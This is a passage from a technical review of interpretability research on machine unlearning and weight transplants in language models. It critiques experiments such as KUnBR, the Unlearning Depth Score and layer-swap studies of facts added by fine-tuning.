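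Real repairs move many logits together, so these numbers exaggerate the mismatch, but it is real. Even adding a constant to all the logits, which leaves every probability unchanged, lowers the score. The study reports no other measure for the repaired models, such as the probability of the correct answer or the answers they wrote. The value-vector restoration is worth rerunning with the log-probability of the answer words as the score, to check that the null result isn't partly an effect of the measure.

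The score also gives late layers an advantage. A model computes its logits from the final residual stream. If Δ stands for the difference between the original and unlearned models, then

ΔX_final = ΔX_in + ΔA₃₀ + ΔM₃₀ + ΔA₃₁ + ΔM₃₁ + ΔA₃₂ + ΔM₃₂

where X_in is the stream entering layer 30. Patching the coefficients of the last three layers removes most of the three ΔM terms outright, and only the final normalization and the unembedding matrix come afterwards. A patch around layer 15 has to pass through some 15 unlearned layers, any of which may undo it.

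If the stream entering layer 30 had already differed greatly from the original's, patching the last three MLPs would have left most of the gap in place. The score of 0.8 is therefore good evidence that most of the difference in logits enters the stream in the last few layers, though the weights responsible for it may still be in any earlier layer.

Some of that difference may be unrelated to the forgotten concept. In a separate experiment, Hong and colleagues trained models with DPO, NPO, NPO plus a penalty for diverging from the original model, and gradient difference. After each epoch, they compared the models' answers with the original answers using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. As the overlap fell on questions about the concept, it also fell on unrelated questions. For a model trained to forget diabetes, one unrelated question was about Pakistan's currency. A lower BLEU score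 can mean that an answer is wrong or just worded differently.

Hong and colleagues see this as a consequence of their mechanism, because if unlearning alters how the model retrieves knowledge in general, it must also impair other knowledge. But ordinary side effects of heavy training would produce the same pattern. The finding also affects how to read the KRS. If a model's style has drifted, its logits on Harry Potter questions will differ for reasons unrelated to Harry Potter, and a patch that removes the drift will score well. Computing the KRS of the late coefficients on the unrelated questions would show how much of the 0.8 is specific to the forgotten concept.

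### What the failed restoration leaves open

Restoring a value vector has little effect if its coefficient stays low. Suppose a value vector in the original model adds 3 to the logit for "Tartu" per unit of its coefficient. With a coefficient of 2, it adds 6. If unlearning cuts the coefficient to 0.1, the restored vector adds only 0.3, whether unlearning had erased the vector or never changed it. Restoring the value vectors would fail in both cases, so the failure alone is weak evidence that unlearning left them unchanged.

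Patching the coefficient does distinguish these cases. With the coefficient restored to 2, an intact vector adds 6 and a wiped one adds nothing. In the last three layers, combining original coefficients with unlearned value vectors brought the KRS to 0.8 or more, so those value vectors must still have most of their original effect. The best evidence that value vectors remain intact comes from these coefficient-patching runs, and it covers only the last three layers.

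The evidence is weaker for the middle layers. Patching coefficients there gives lower scores, which could mean that later layers undo the repair or that the value vectors themselves have changed. The high score from patching the late layers doesn't show which explanation is right, because the original model's late coefficients already reflect whatever its middle layers retrieved with their own value vectors. If unlearning had damaged both the coefficients and the value vectors around layer 15, restoring the value vectors alone would achieve little, and patching the late coefficients would still work.

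Restoring a few layers at a time can also miss forgetting that is spread over many layers. Each run restores the value vectors of at most five of the 32 layers, so if any few unlearned layers are enough to block the answer, every window will fail. One more hybrid per unlearned model, with all 32 original value matrices and everything else unlearned, would have tested this, though it could still fail because of low coefficients. The reverse hybrid, the original model with all 32 unlearned value matrices, would be more informative because its coefficients start from their normal level.

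Measurements on other unlearned models don't support the idea that the null result occurred because training barely changed the value vectors. *reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, a LessWrong post, compares the average weight change across types of matrix. For gradient difference, it was 2.5 (in units of 10⁻⁵) in the MLP matrix that holds the value vectors, 2.3 in the other MLP matrices, and 2.4 and 2.8 in the two groups of attention matrices. The value vectors also changed about as much as the other weights with RMU and with SimNPO, a variant of NPO. If the same is true of the models in the restoration study, their value vectors did change, but the changes mostly didn't affect the output.

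Hong and colleagues also left the unembedding matrix and the normalization weights unrestored, since their cosine similarity with the original was above 0.999. Two matrices of equal size with a cosine of 0.999 can still differ by about 4.5% of that size. There is also no matching figure for the key matrices or the value vectors, so it is unclear whether 0.999 is high compared with those. But when coefficients and attention outputs were patched together, the KRS passed 0.9 with the unlearned unembedding and normalization still in place, so these can't account for much of the gap in logits. As in the vocabulary example, though, a remaining tenth of the total squared difference could still include a large difference for one token.

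### Later experiments

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have restored whole original layers, attention weights or key matrices to a language model unlearned with NPO, RMU or gradient difference. Later work has patched activations, compared hidden states or swapped weights in other kinds of model.

Lee and colleagues patched the residual streams of 150 unlearned versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, made with eight methods on TOFU, into the original model, one layer at a time. This is the reverse of restoring parts of an unlearned model, and it changes no weights. A score of 0 means that the original model can decode the forgotten facts from the unlearned model's states as well as from its own, and 1 means that it does no better than with a retain model's states. For the configuration of each method that ranked best overall (chosen without using this score), gradient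 difference scored 0.515, NPO 0.619 and RMU 0.667. By this measure, much but not all of the knowledge had disappeared from the states. The scores are averages weighted towards the layers where the retain model differs most from the original, so they don't show at what depth the loss began.

The result of any restoration probably depends on the unlearning method. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) found that editing activations at the few layers RMU trains could reverse its effect, but that no single layer was enough for NPO or DPO. If weights behave similarly, restoring any one layer of an NPO model might have little effect.

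*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares the hidden states of models before and after unlearning on the same inputs in five languages. The cosine similarity stays very high through the first two thirds of the layers, with a slightly larger drop for Chinese, and then falls sharply. The paper concludes that unlearning mainly alters the last stages of producing an answer and leaves the encoded knowledge largely intact. This fits the high scores for late coefficients but has the same weakness, because a small change in layer 10 can leave the cosine close to 1 and still grow into a large difference by layer 30. Similarity measures have also done poorly at detecting knowledge. Lee and colleagues used another one, CKA, to separate models that had trained on the forget set from models that hadn't. It scored 0.648, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, while their patching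 score reached 0.971.

*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) swaps weights in knowledge-graph embeddings rather than language models. Knowledge-graph embeddings store one row of numbers per entity and use the rows to predict facts such as where someone was born. The paper trains an unlearned model further until the forgotten facts come back, then builds hybrids that take one block of weights from the further-trained model and the rest from the unlearned one. Swapping in only the rows for entities in the forgotten facts reproduced 95% to 105% of the recovery. This localizes the recovery only loosely, because those rows belong to 11,412 of the 14,541 entities. A model trained from scratch without the facts learned them through the same rows when given the same further training, so the swap shows where the facts entered the model but not whether they had been there before.

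## What happens when unlearned layers are put into the original model?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the simplest version of this experiment, which would be to copy one layer from an unlearned language model into the original and ask about Odile Marrant again. Two studies come close. KUnBR, an unlearning method, copies unlearned weights into the original model but trains them further before the result is tested. The Unlearning Depth Score needs no further training, but it moves hidden states, not weights.

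The gap matters because an unlearned layer can block the answer when put into the original model, even if restoring the original layer in the unlearned model recovers very little, as the two-layer example showed.

### KUnBR and the idea of cover layers

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, try to explain why an unlearned model retrained on some of the forgotten questions often starts answering the others too. They suspect that ordinary unlearning turns a few layers, which they call cover layers, into a filter that keeps the answer out of the output, and leaves the layers that hold the answer mostly unchanged.

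Guo and colleagues cite Hong and colleagues for this, and interpret their study as showing that unlearning modifies only a small subset of layers. But the coefficients patched in that study were activations, so the results don't show that only a few layers' weights changed. Guo and colleagues also don't identify which layers are the cover layers, so the cover layers are a hypothesis.

According to the KUnBR (Knowledge Density-Guided Unlearning via Blocks Reinsertion) paper, cover layers also hinder further unlearning. Training updates an early layer using a gradient passed back through every later layer. If a late layer already keeps "Tartu" from the output, small changes to an early layer hardly affect the probability of "Tartu", so the early layer receives little gradient. KUnBR avoids this by training early layers inside the original model, which has no cover layers.

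The method starts with a warm-up, in which gradient difference trains all the weights of the original model and produces an ordinary unlearned model. KUnBR then computes a "knowledge density" for each layer ℓ:

K(ℓ) = average over the forget set of Σ |∂L/∂w|

The sum runs over all weights w in the layer, and L is the negative log-probability of the correct answer. Dividing K(ℓ) by its total over all layers gives each layer's share. Guo and colleagues group neighbouring layers into blocks, add up the shares in each block, and choose the blocks with the highest totals. Their main experiments use LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-beta, each with 32 layers. They divide each model into eight blocks of four layers and choose six of the blocks.

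Next, KUnBR copies one chosen block from the unlearned model into the same position in the original. The other 28 layers stay frozen while gradient difference trains the block to lower the probability of forget-set answers and preserve performance on the retain set. KUnBR then puts the block back into the unlearned model and repeats the process with the next chosen block. At the end, six blocks have had this extra training and two have had only the warm-up.

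One of those two is always the last block, because Guo and colleagues exclude any block that contains the last two layers. Density rises sharply in these layers, and they suspect this is because the layers produce the output, not because they store knowledge. They also report that updating only the last two layers gave poor unlearning despite the large gradients. With blocks of four, the rule excludes layers 29 to 32, which keep their warm-up weights in the finished model. If the cover layers are at the end of the network, KUnBR therefore leaves them in place and works on the layers before them.

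### What the density score measures

A large gradient means that small changes to a layer's weights would change the loss a lot, but it doesn't mean the layer holds much knowledge. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this for the last two layers, but the method doesn't check whether other layers score highly for similar reasons.

The score also depends on the probability the model still gives each answer. For a one-token answer with probability p, the gradient of L at that token's logit has size 1 − p. This is 0.01 if the model gives "Tartu" a probability of 0.99, and 0.90 if it gives it 0.10. KUnBR computes density on the unlearned model, so facts that the warm-up has already suppressed tend to dominate the average. Dividing by the total over layers doesn't correct this, because it happens after the averaging over questions.

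The same arithmetic complicates the blocked-gradient explanation. Gradient difference raises L on the forget set, so its gradient at the output grows as the answer becomes less likely. If early layers still receive too little gradient, the layers in between must be weakening it. They may well do so, but the paper doesn't compare gradient sizes in the unlearned model with those in the hybrid.

In the main experiments, KUnBR used six of the seven eligible blocks, so the density ranking only determined which block to leave out. A separate comparison tested the ranking more directly. Choosing blocks near the output barely lowered accuracy on the forget set, and choosing blocks near the input lowered it slightly. Treating all blocks alike worked a little better, and choosing by density worked best. This is some evidence that density helps identify useful blocks to train, but those blocks are not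 necessarily where the model stores the facts.

### How well the method resists retraining

Guo and colleagues retrain each unlearned model on one part of the forget set and test it on questions from another part. The questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, first after unlearning and then after retraining. Lower is better for both.

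| Forget set | Original model | KUnBR | Gradient difference | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Birthdays (invented people) | 99.3% | 36.9% → 43.9% | 64.9% → 80.2% | 71.3% → 78.3% |
| WMDP-Deduped (hazardous knowledge) | 65.6% | 29.2% → 38.8% | 30.5% → 62.4% | 35.6% → 58.4% |
| Years (dates of 20th-century events) | 63.2% | 25.9% → 36.0% | 25.9% → 68.3% | 26.5% → 67.7% |
| MMLU (general exam questions) | 54.7% | 16.5% → 28.0% | 35.0% → 57.6% | 31.2% → 38.8% |

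On Years, KUnBR and gradient difference look identical before retraining but are 32 points apart afterward. The results for Zephyr are more mixed. Retraining brought KUnBR to only 28.5% on Years, against 58.9% for gradient difference, but on Random Birthdays gradient difference was slightly lower, at 46.5% against 47.1%.

The transplant may not be the reason for this, because the paper's ablation doesn't seem to isolate its effect. Accuracy after retraining on Years is 68.3% without re-insertion, compared with 36.0% with it, but the ablation's figures are the same as those for the gradient difference baseline, which used a different setting. According to the appendix, the weight on the retain-set loss was 1 for gradient difference and 0.1 for KUnBR. KUnBR was therefore penalized much less for losing other knowledge, and that alone could make its forgetting more thorough.

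Another ablation drops the warm-up, so the block that KUnBR inserts comes from a model that has had no unlearning. That block is identical to the one it replaces, and the method reduces to training blocks one at a time. On Years, this did almost as well as the full method, with 36.7% after retraining. On WMDP-Deduped it did much worse, with 56.6% against 38.8% for the full method. Starting from unlearned weights seems to matter for some kinds of knowledge but hardly at all for others.

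The results also vary irregularly with the number of blocks treated. With the network divided into four blocks, accuracy on Years after retraining was 25.9% when KUnBR treated one block, 45.6% when it treated two and 25.9% when it treated three. If the highest-ranked block held most of the knowledge, treating another block should not make the knowledge easier to recover. The blocks may interact badly when recombined, since each was trained while surrounded by original blocks, or the results may vary a lot from run to run.

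### Why KUnBR is only indirect evidence of location

KUnBR trains blocks of layers, and training can make a block suppress a fact it never stored. If gradient difference can update only layers 9 to 12, it will lower the probability of "Tartu" by changing those layers, for example so that they add a vector to the residual stream that cancels the answer. Success would show that these layers can block the answer, but not that they stored it or that the warm-up had made them forget it.

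Resistance to retraining has a similar alternative explanation. KUnBR trains each chosen block to suppress the answer on its own, with original layers everywhere else. The finished model may therefore contain six separate changes, each enough to prevent the answer "Tartu". This is the "either change is enough" pattern with six blocks in place of two layers. Retraining might be difficult because it has to undo all six changes, even if the fact is still stored in the model. This explanation can be tested by swapping blocks. Restoring any one original block should recover almost nothing, while transplanting any one finished block into the original model should remove most of the answers.

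For each chosen block, KUnBR builds a hybrid model with four unlearned layers and 28 original ones, then trains it further. Apart from the embeddings, this is the same hybrid you'd get by restoring the other seven blocks of the unlearned model. The paper reports accuracy only for finished models, not for the hybrids before further training. Testing a hybrid at that stage on the forget set would show how much of the forgetting its four unlearned layers cause by themselves, and testing it on unrelated questions would show whether they do general damage. Testing all eight blocks would take eight evaluations and no training.

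*Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports this kind of measurement for multimodal models (models that handle images as well as text) fine-tuned to know certain identities. It copies weights from a fine-tuned model into the pretrained one, which lacks the knowledge, and measures the gain in answer score with no further training. The reason for copying weights also applies to unlearning. A layer that matters when the model runs may only pass on information that other layers store, in which case copying its weights should change little.

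### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee and colleagues patch activations instead. Their Unlearning Depth Score, published in May 2026, measures how much of a forgotten fact the original model can still recover from the unlearned model's hidden states.

For each question, they feed the models the question and the correct answer up to the fact, for example "Odile Marrant was born in". They save the residual stream after one layer at the positions where the model predicts the words of the fact, and write it over the same positions in the original model. The original's remaining layers then process the patched stream as usual. The drop at layer ℓ is

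D(ℓ) = log p(fact, original model) − log p(fact, original model with the patch at ℓ)

averaged over the tokens of the fact.

The baselining stage takes the patched states from the retain model, which never saw the fact. This gives D_retain(ℓ), the drop to expect when the knowledge is completely absent. Only layers where this drop exceeds 0.05 count towards the score. The quantification stage repeats the procedure with the unlearned model's states and gives D_unlearned(ℓ). The layer erasure ratio is

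E(ℓ) = D_unlearned(ℓ) / D_retain(ℓ), limited to between 0 and 1

The score for a question is the average of E(ℓ) over the counted layers, weighted by D_retain(ℓ), with 0 meaning intact and 1 meaning erased. If no ratio hits its limits, the weights cancel the denominators, so the score is the sum of the unlearned drops divided by the sum of the retain drops.

Lee and colleagues work through one question whose answer is "historical fiction". The unlearned model was trained using DPO, with "I don't know" as the preferred response. It has 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15, and they report figures for every other layer.

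| Layer | Drop with retain model's state | Drop with unlearned model's state | Erasure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

At layer 7, the unlearned model's state slightly helps the original model, so the ratio would be negative and the limit sets it to 0. The retain drops in the table add up to 4.249, and the unlearned drops, with layer 7 counted as 0, add up to 0.862. Dividing the second sum by the first gives a score of 0.20 for these five layers. Lee and colleagues report 0.209 over all the counted layers. By this measure, about four fifths of the knowledge is still readable.

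After layer 15, only the final normalization and the unembedding matrix remain, so the drop in the last row is close to the difference between the two models' ordinary outputs. A drop of 0.436 means that the unlearned model gives each token of "historical fiction" about 65% of the probability that the original gives it (e^−0.436 ≈ 0.65). For the retain model, the figure is 18%. The test supplies the words leading up to the answer and scores only what follows, which is past the point where the unlearned model would have refused. A model trained to say "I don't know" can therefore still give the answer much of its original probability.

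### How well the score holds up

Lee and colleagues tested the score on 30 models that had trained on the forget set and 30 that hadn't. Its faithfulness, which is how well it tells the two groups apart, was 0.971, the best of the 20 measures they compared. This means that if you pick one model from each group at random, the score ranks the pair correctly 97.1% of the time. The best cutoff between the groups was 0.77.

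The score also behaves roughly like a proportion. When the patched states came from 1-billion-parameter models that had missed 10%, 50% and 100% of the forget set, it was 0.153, 0.496 and 1.000. Only the first two scores test this, because the 100% model was also the baseline and so scores 1.000 automatically. At 8 billion parameters, those two scores fell to 0.101 and 0.455, which suggests that scores from models of different sizes aren't quite comparable.

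Lee and colleagues tested the score's robustness using the 150 models unlearned with eight methods. They compressed the models' weights to 4 bits, separately retrained the models on the forget set for one epoch, and measured how stable the score was in each case. For retraining, they used the retain model's change as the standard. Stability was 0.968 under compression and 0.900 under retraining, which combine to 0.932. These figures exclude models that had lost more than a fifth of their general ability and models that the score had not classed as unlearned, so they show that a verdict of "erased" is stable but don't cover models with low scores.

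### What the case studies add

The apparent depth of forgetting can depend on the readout method, as the question about historical fiction shows. The logit lens skips the remaining layers and applies the final normalization and unembedding directly to an intermediate state. With this method, the fact appeared to be completely gone from layers 7 to 13, and the overall score was 0.801. Patching gave 0.209 for the same fact in the same model. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning had shifted the states into a form that the unembedding matrix can't decode but that the original model's later layers can still use. At layer 15, where no later layers remain, both methods give 0.254.

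Another case study covers models trained in the ordinary way to answer "I don't know". In one of them, yes/no questions scored 0.624, while names, titles and descriptions scored below 0.05. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" acts as a negation of a yes/no answer and so changes deeper layers, but is unrelated in meaning to a person's name.

A simpler explanation for the difference between 0.624 and 0.05 may be the position of the fact in the answer. The paper's appendix shows that for a yes/no question, the test supplies no text before the fact, because the answer starts with "Yes". The model learned to write "I don't know" at the start of the answer too. For a name, the test first supplies something like "The author's full name is", so the refusal no longer competes with the fact. Scoring yes/no answers with a few words in front of them would help test this explanation, though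 there were only 21 yes/no questions.

Settings matter about as much as the choice of method. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 raised the best-ranked NPO model's score from 0.619 to 0.818, past the 0.77 cutoff. Among the best-ranked models of the other methods, SimNPO scored 0.739. AltPO, a version of DPO that trains a model to prefer a plausible wrong answer to the true one, scored 0.816. UNDIAL, which trains a model to copy its own predictions with the true answer's logit lowered, scored highest at 0.871, but it came seventh of eight in the overall ranking because it did badly on tests meant to detect whether a model was trained on given texts. Claims that NPO leaves knowledge in the hidden states, or that another method removes it, should therefore specify the settings.

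### What a layer's erasure ratio can mean

Lee and colleagues call the layers that pass the 0.05 threshold knowledge-encoding layers. On average, 10.9 of the 16 layers qualify for each question. This makes sense if the fact enters the residual stream at some depth and stays there, since every later layer's output will then contain it. So high a count would be strange if "knowledge-encoding" meant that a layer's own weights store the fact.

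The appendix on components fits this reading. It compares four places to patch within each layer, using the retain model's states. Patching the full layer output gives the largest drop at every depth, and its lead grows in the later layers. This is expected because the full output contains everything the layers below have written, while the output of one attention or MLP module contains only what that module adds. The comparison doesn't cover unlearned models, so it doesn't show whether forgetting works mainly through attention or the MLPs.

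A high erasure ratio after a layer doesn't mean that unlearning changed that layer's weights. The RMU models show this most clearly. When RMU targets layer 5, it trains only layers 3 to 5, so the weights of layer 12 don't change. If the state after layer 12 has a high erasure ratio, the damage comes from layers 3 to 5, and layer 12 passes it on.

Another problem is that a state pushed towards RMU's random target vector may be so unlike anything in the original model that the later layers can't use it, even if it still contains information about the fact. The ratio would then wrongly indicate erasure.

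Low ratios in early layers can be misleading for a different reason. The patch covers only the positions that predict the fact, so the original model's states remain at earlier positions, including the one for "Marrant", and attention in later layers can retrieve the birthplace from those states. This is probably why patches in the first few layers have so little effect even when the states come from the retain model. Comparing the drop with D_retain(ℓ) corrects for much of this, since the original model can retrieve the fact this way in both stages.

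Patching the unlearned model's states into a model that was never trained on the fact, as Kim and colleagues did with their retain model, would remove the problem. It would show whether those states still carry the answer by themselves.

A small change would also turn Lee and colleagues' experiment into a test of weights. If they patched every token position, not only the ones that predict the fact, the output would match that of the original model with its embeddings and layers 0 to ℓ replaced by the unlearned ones. Comparing layer ℓ with layer ℓ − 1 would then show the effect of adding one more unlearned layer, though only on top of all the unlearned layers below it. With the present design, patching across models finds where information takes effect during a run, as Sun and colleagues put it, which can be many layers after the weights that produced it.

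Neither version isolates a single layer's weights. To do that, someone has to copy only layer 12 into the original model and test that model without further training. A full depth score takes about 19 seconds for a 1-billion-parameter model on one graphics card, and 16 single-layer transplants should take a similar time. The 150 unlearned models come from Open-Unlearning, a framework for comparing unlearning methods, so the experiment wouldn't need new training.

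## What have weight swaps shown about knowledge added by fine-tuning?

Researchers have studied weight swaps much more extensively in models that gained a fact or a skill than in models that lost one. These experiments copy some of the weights from a fine-tuned model that has the knowledge into its base model, which lacks it, and test whether the base model gains the knowledge. The results are easier to interpret than with unlearning because the base model never learned the facts. If it answers correctly after the swap, the copied weights must have supplied something it lacked, whereas an unlearned model might still contain the answer.

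The results fairly consistently show that MLP weights matter more than attention weights, but they differ on which layers matter, partly because the studies measure different things.

### How few weights are enough

In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest set of fine-tuned weights that would give a base model a new skill. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, an older language model with about 100 million weights, on 13 tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They built hybrids of the base and fine-tuned models, using a separate switch γ for each weight to select its base or fine-tuned value.

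There are too many combinations of 100 million switches to try them all, so Panigrahi and colleagues let each switch take any value between 0 and 1 and adjusted them with 100 steps of gradient descent to lower the hybrid's error on the task. They started from a small set of the weights that had changed most, which did much worse without this adjustment. The final sets contained at most 0.01% of the weights, or fewer than 8,500. With the larger of two training datasets, swapping these weights into the base model gave it at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on every task, with no further training.

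Keeping 95% of the accuracy is easier than reaching a recovery fraction of 0.95, because guessing already gets some answers right. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, the hybrid scored 84.7%, down from 88.0%. It kept 96% of the accuracy, but if the base model only guesses, at 50%, the recovery fraction is (84.7 − 50)/(88.0 − 50), or 0.91.

Adjusting the switches to lower the task error is also a kind of training, so it can find a set of weights that works even if the fine-tuned model doesn't rely mainly on that set. The small sets existed in models fine-tuned with plain stochastic gradient descent. In models fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, now the usual optimizer for language models, they existed only if training also penalized the total size of the weight changes. When AdamW trained one model on several tasks together, small task-specific sets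 appeared without the penalty. So how concentrated a change is in a few weights depends on the training as well as the skill.

Panigrahi and colleagues list unlearning as a possible application of their method. A later method, *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024), uses an explicit penalty to control how many weights are swapped and performs about as well as theirs on language tasks.

### Swapping weights token by token

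Nief and colleagues narrow the swap to particular words in the prompt. Their method, dynamic weight grafting, relies on the fact that a transformer can process a prompt one token at a time. For each token it has processed, the model saves the vectors that attention needs to look back at it. The procedure repeats four steps for every token:

1. Copy the chosen fine-tuned weights into the base model.
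2. Run the token through all the layers.
3. Save its attention vectors.
4. Put the base weights back.

Processing later tokens uses the saved vectors, regardless of which weights produced them. A single run can therefore process "Brad Pitt" with the fine-tuned model and "starred in a movie" with the base model.

Nief and colleagues generated 1,000 invented film records, each with two actors, a title, a main character, a year, a genre, a city and box-office earnings. They put every record into five short article templates and five question-and-answer templates, which made about 10,000 training texts. In the main dataset, the actors are real but the films are invented, so the base models could not have learned the pairings earlier. They fine-tuned four models: GPT-2 XL (48 layers), Pythia 2.8B (32), Gemma 1.1 2B (18) and Llama 3.2 1B (16).

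The test prompt has the form "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". An answer counts as correct if the first token of the co-star's name is among the model's five most likely next tokens.

| Tokens that use fine-tuned weights | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| The actor's name and the last token | close to the fully fine-tuned model |
| All tokens except those | near zero, like the base model |
| All tokens except the last | near zero, apart from GPT-2 XL |
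| The last token only | partial, and much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |

Nief and colleagues explain this with two routes to the answer. In the enrichment route, the fine-tuned weights add information about the co-star to the residual stream while the model processes "Brad Pitt". Attention can later carry this information to the end of the prompt. In the recall route, the model finds the co-star at the last token, "with". This can work even if the base model processed the name and added nothing about the film.

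They report that either route is sometimes enough by itself. For this prompt, though, enrichment alone seems to have achieved little outside GPT-2 XL (third row of the table). In the other three models, accuracy was near zero whenever the last token used base weights, even if every other token used fine-tuned ones.

Top-5 accuracy is also a lenient measure. In one example where only the last token used fine-tuned weights, Gemma gave the first name "John" a probability of 90% and the correct name, "Uta", 0.8%, but the answer counted as correct because "Uta" ranked fifth. Nief and colleagues chose this measure partly because their hybrids often put most of the probability on common words. The overall pattern was the same with stricter and looser cutoffs, but each route alone looked weaker under the stricter ones.

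The pattern also held for invented actors and for real films with shuffled casts, where training contradicted what a model might already know. In a more natural test, Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, with five rewordings of each article. The name and the last token together again recovered nearly everything, although each alone recovered less than with the invented films.

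### The fact and the form of the answer

Fine-tuning on film facts also teaches a model sentence patterns, such as that an actor's name follows "starred in a movie with". A transplant can therefore raise the score without transferring any particular fact. To separate knowledge of the patterns from knowledge of the facts, Nief and colleagues used the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on "A starred with B" does not learn to complete "B starred with".

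A task model was trained on each pairing in one direction only, and a relation model on both directions. Both models can produce the form of the sentence, but only the relation model can complete it in the reverse direction. Copying weights from the relation model into the task model at the last token therefore mostly tests for the fact itself rather than the sentence form.

In Gemma and Llama, swapping in the MLPs and attention output matrices from the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the accuracy. The output matrices write the results of attention into the residual stream. Leaving them out hurt accuracy, but adding the rest of the attention weights made little difference.

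Nief and colleagues then built a hybrid by replacing parts of the base model with parts of the relation and task models. At the last token, they used the relation model's MLPs and attention output matrices, and the task model's other attention weights. The hybrid also needed the task model's attention at the actor's name. This suggests that attention learns how to handle this type of sentence, and that the late MLPs, with the output matrices, supply the specific co-star. The evidence covers only the recall route and comes mainly from Gemma and Llama, because recall was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

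This is weight-swap evidence for a role of late MLPs, which the experiments by Hong and colleagues on unlearned models did not provide. However, it concerns facts that a model had just learned, and it doesn't separate the keys from the value vectors because each swap replaced a whole MLP.

### Shares that add up to 137%

*Where Identity Lives* compares MLP and attention weights in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Fine-tuning taught the model facts about invented people, so it could answer "Where does this person live?" from a photograph. The paper copies the fine-tuned MLP weights, the attention weights, or both into the model as it was before this fine-tuning. It measures the gain from each swap as the average rise in the log-probability of the full correct answer.

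Copying the MLP weights alone gave 79% of the gain from copying both the MLP and attention weights, and copying the attention weights alone gave 58%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the two gains overlap. Adding the attention weights after the MLP weights contributed only the remaining 21%, while adding the MLP weights after the attention weights contributed 42%. Each share depends on the order of copying, but the MLP share is larger both when comparing the weights copied first and when comparing those copied second.

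The overlap could arise even if the model doesn't store the same facts twice, because log-probability can't rise above 0, which leaves the second transplant less room to help. Suppose the base model gives a one-token answer a probability of 4.7%, which is −3 in log-odds, and each transplant independently adds 3. Either one alone raises the probability to 50%, and both together raise it to 95%. The log-probability rises by 2.36 with one transplant and by 3.00 with both, so each alone achieves 79% of the combined gain and the two shares add up to 157%, even though their contributions are separate. Measuring the gain in log-odds as well would show how much of the overlap comes from this ceiling.

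Unlike the film experiments, this one has no control for the form of the answer. The score counts every word in an answer such as "The person currently resides in Munich, Germany", and the base model was not trained on the wording of these profiles, so some of the gain may come from learning that wording. Copying weights from a model fine-tuned on other invented people would show how much.

The fine-tuning also used LoRA, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a few directions, so facts learned by training all the weights could end up elsewhere. The results come from a single training run, but the advantage of the MLPs reappeared in a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

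### How the order of copying shapes the layer curve

To find out which layers matter, *Where Identity Lives* copies the fine-tuned MLP weights in prefixes that grow from layer 0 to all 32 layers. The gain credited to a layer is the extra log-probability when that layer joins the prefix:

gain(N) = Δ(layers 0 to N) − Δ(layers 0 to N − 1)

where Δ is the total gain over the base model. The gains rise through layers 4 to 7, are largest in layers 8 to 15, and then fall.

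At least part of the fall probably comes from the design, because the answer has already gained most of the probability it can by the time the prefix reaches the upper layers. Suppose that each of the 32 layers adds 0.3 to the answer's log-odds, starting from −3. Even though every layer contributes equally to the log-odds, the gain in log-probability would fall from 0.28 at the first layer to 0.14 at the eleventh and 0.01 at the twenty-first.

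The ceiling can't explain the rise through layers 4 to 7, because it would make the earliest gains the largest. But the order of copying can also matter if, for example, layer 3 prepares information that only the fine-tuned layer 9 can use. Copying layer 3 then has no visible effect until layer 9 is copied too, and the gain from both is attributed to layer 9. Copying layers from the top down would test both explanations. If layers 8 to 15 still had the largest gains, the case that they matter most would be much stronger.

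The paper also ran activation patching, replacing the person's photograph or name and then restoring internal states one at a time. For questions with a photograph, the MLP effect was largest in layers 7 to 12, which overlaps with the transplant peak. For questions with a name, it was largest in layers 0 to 5. The paper concludes from the overlap that the early-to-middle MLPs store identities, and then restricts unlearning to the MLP layers it located. The overlap is encouraging for photographs, but for names the two methods locate the effect at different depths.

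### Sources and collectors

Sun and colleagues' central question is whether weight swaps and activation patching should agree at all. They compared the two methods on single attention heads and MLP neurons, using pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. The skill they tested was following an instruction about format, such as answering in capital letters or avoiding commas.

They copy all of a neuron's parameters, but only an attention head's query weights, which determine what the head attends to, and its output weights, which determine what it outputs. They leave out the head's key and value weights because several heads share these in newer Llama models, so copying them for one head would also change the others.

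A format instruction affects a whole response, so the probability of a single token is a poor score. Sun and colleagues built a score from the residual stream instead. They ran the tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction, took the difference between its states at one layer and position, and averaged the differences to get a vector v. A model's score F is the similarity between its own state at that point and v. The restoration score of a component c is

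E(c) = average of [F(base with c copied) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

This measure is the recovery fraction, computed on an internal state instead of the answer. In a check, adding v to the base model's state made the model follow the instruction about as well as the tuned one. The experiments include only the six instructions for which this worked reliably, so the findings may not hold for instructions that leave a less clear trace in the residual stream.

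Weight swaps pointed to neurons in early layers, while activation patching pointed to heads in middle layers. Copying the early neurons as a group into the base model restored much more of the skill than copying the middle heads did, and disabling those neurons in the tuned model badly damaged the skill. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons create an internal signal to follow the instruction, and that the middle heads collect this signal and pass it on.

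The researchers tested the connection by tracing back from each of the 20 most important heads to the 200 earlier neurons whose weight changes best supported its input. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, about 35% of these neurons were also on the list from weight swaps. Some of this overlap probably comes from the method, since both lists appear to be made by multiplying the same weight changes by gradients of the same score. The group restorations are stronger evidence because they involve copying the chosen weights and observing how the model then behaves.

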